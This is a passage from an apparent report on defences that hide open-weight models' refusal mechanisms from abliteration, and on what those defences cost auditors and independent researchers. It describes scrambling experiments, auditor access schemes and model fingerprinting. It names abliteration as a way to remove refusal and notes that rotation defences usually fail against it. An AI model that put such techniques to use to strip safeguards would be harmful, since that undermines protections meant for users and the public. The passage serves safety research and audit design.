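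They randomly reassigned the number that stands for each token and trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the result. They compared it with the standard GPT-2 on a simple task. In a sentence where John and Mary go shopping and John gives away a bag, the model must predict that Mary receives it.

Hiding impaired the analysis of individual neurons most, because their activations no longer matched those of the standard model. Florencio and Barton also report that the contributions of individual tokens became too noisy for reconstructing a user's prompt. But they could still identify which attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer, contributed most to the answer.

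Activation patching also still mostly worked on the scrambled model. In this method, researchers copy activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that gives the wrong answer, and see whether the output improves. The same parts of the sentence mattered in both models. The standard model finished most of the computation by layer 8 of 12, while the scrambled model spread it out more and continued through the last three layers.

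This is weak evidence about hidden refusal because Florencio and Barton studied one small model on one task unrelated to safety. Changing the tokens' numbers is also only a relabelling, so we would expect the model to learn much the same computation. Some of the differences between neurons could come from training a second model. More surprisingly, attention heads with the same numbers mattered most in both models, even though heads within a layer start out interchangeable and separate training runs usually give them different roles. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment to explain this.

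The result fits the fact that rotating the refusal direction, a simple defence, usually failed to stop abliteration. Light scrambling hinders auditors only a little, but it also does little to stop attackers, because both groups' tools still work. A defence that blocked every method of finding the parts that control refusal would hinder auditors much more.

### Giving auditors a way in

Developers could give trusted auditors access that the public doesn't have. AMRA, DDO and Fool's Gold work only if the undefended checkpoint stays private, but developers could let these auditors test it. With INSEP, which adds an adapter to the original weights, they could let auditors test those weights without the adapter. This would avoid most of the distortions, but every extra copy could leak, and a leak would make the defence useless.

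Supervised access reduces that risk by letting evaluators work on the developer's computers without taking a copy of the weights. Evaluators would need permission to fine-tune the model and read its activations, because the tests described here can't be run through a service that only returns answers. They would also need to be free to publish unfavourable results. A developer that controlled the tools, the time and the publication of results could prevent a serious audit without refusing one.

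Another option is to publish the method but share its details only with auditors. For DDO, these could include the list of altered neurons, which would let auditors switch off the decoys. This would follow Kerckhoffs's principle, although attackers could still look for the details in the released weights.

Russinovich has a similar policy for his research materials. He releases the training code and numerical results, withholds the models and false answers, and shares the full grading instructions only with vetted researchers. He acknowledges that others can't exactly reproduce his training runs from the public code alone. They can examine the method but have to trust him for part of the evidence.

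### Matching the audited model to the released one

If auditors test a private model, somebody has to verify that the public one came from it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can only show whether two files are identical, and the defended and undefended weights differ by design. Hurtado found that his audit failed when someone passed off an already abliterated model as the trusted original. He recommends that publishers sign the original's fingerprint or use secure hardware to record a model's history. Even with a signature, auditors would have to take the developer's word for how the two models were related.

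Auditors could check this themselves by applying the defence to the undefended model and comparing the result with the released weights. That would be practical for DDO, which runs in minutes once the settings are known. Fool's Gold would be harder to check because its training takes much longer, and small numerical differences between computers could prevent an exact match. Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained might eventually replace this check, but Casper and colleagues say such proofs currently require far too much computing for large models.

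Even a confirmed link wouldn't prove that the released and undefended models behave alike. Fool's Gold made gpt-oss-20b give more wrong answers about ordinary laboratory work before any attack. Auditors would therefore need to test the released model for its effects on users and the undefended one for its most dangerous abilities. The release decision would depend on the defence only if the undefended model were too dangerous to release. The developer would then need strong evidence that the defence worked, including results from people trying to break the released model.

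The model a developer tests can differ from the one it releases, even when the developer isn't trying to hide refusal. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, which it described as having similar abilities to the released model, and noted that the results weren't exactly comparable with those in the model card. Because OpenAI published the final weights, outsiders with enough computing power can repeat the tests on them. If a defence distorted those tests, outsiders might need OpenAI's help to repeat them.

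### What independent researchers would lose

Access schemes would probably favour established organisations. Florencio and Barton were undergraduates when they did their experiment, and Hurtado ran his audit on a single workstation. Researchers like them can study open-weight models without asking the developer, but they might not qualify as trusted auditors. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently offer legal protection for good-faith safety research, and that some hinder it with legal or technical obstacles.

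Without an undefended copy of a model, independent researchers would find it harder to check the developer's safety claims. They might also publish wrong conclusions without knowing that a defence had affected their measurements. A public notice naming the defence would reduce that danger, and it should do little to weaken a defence meant to withstand attackers who know about it. But the notice wouldn't give researchers an undefended copy. That loss would be greatest for new models with abilities that no public model has, and developers also have the most reason to use these defences on those models.
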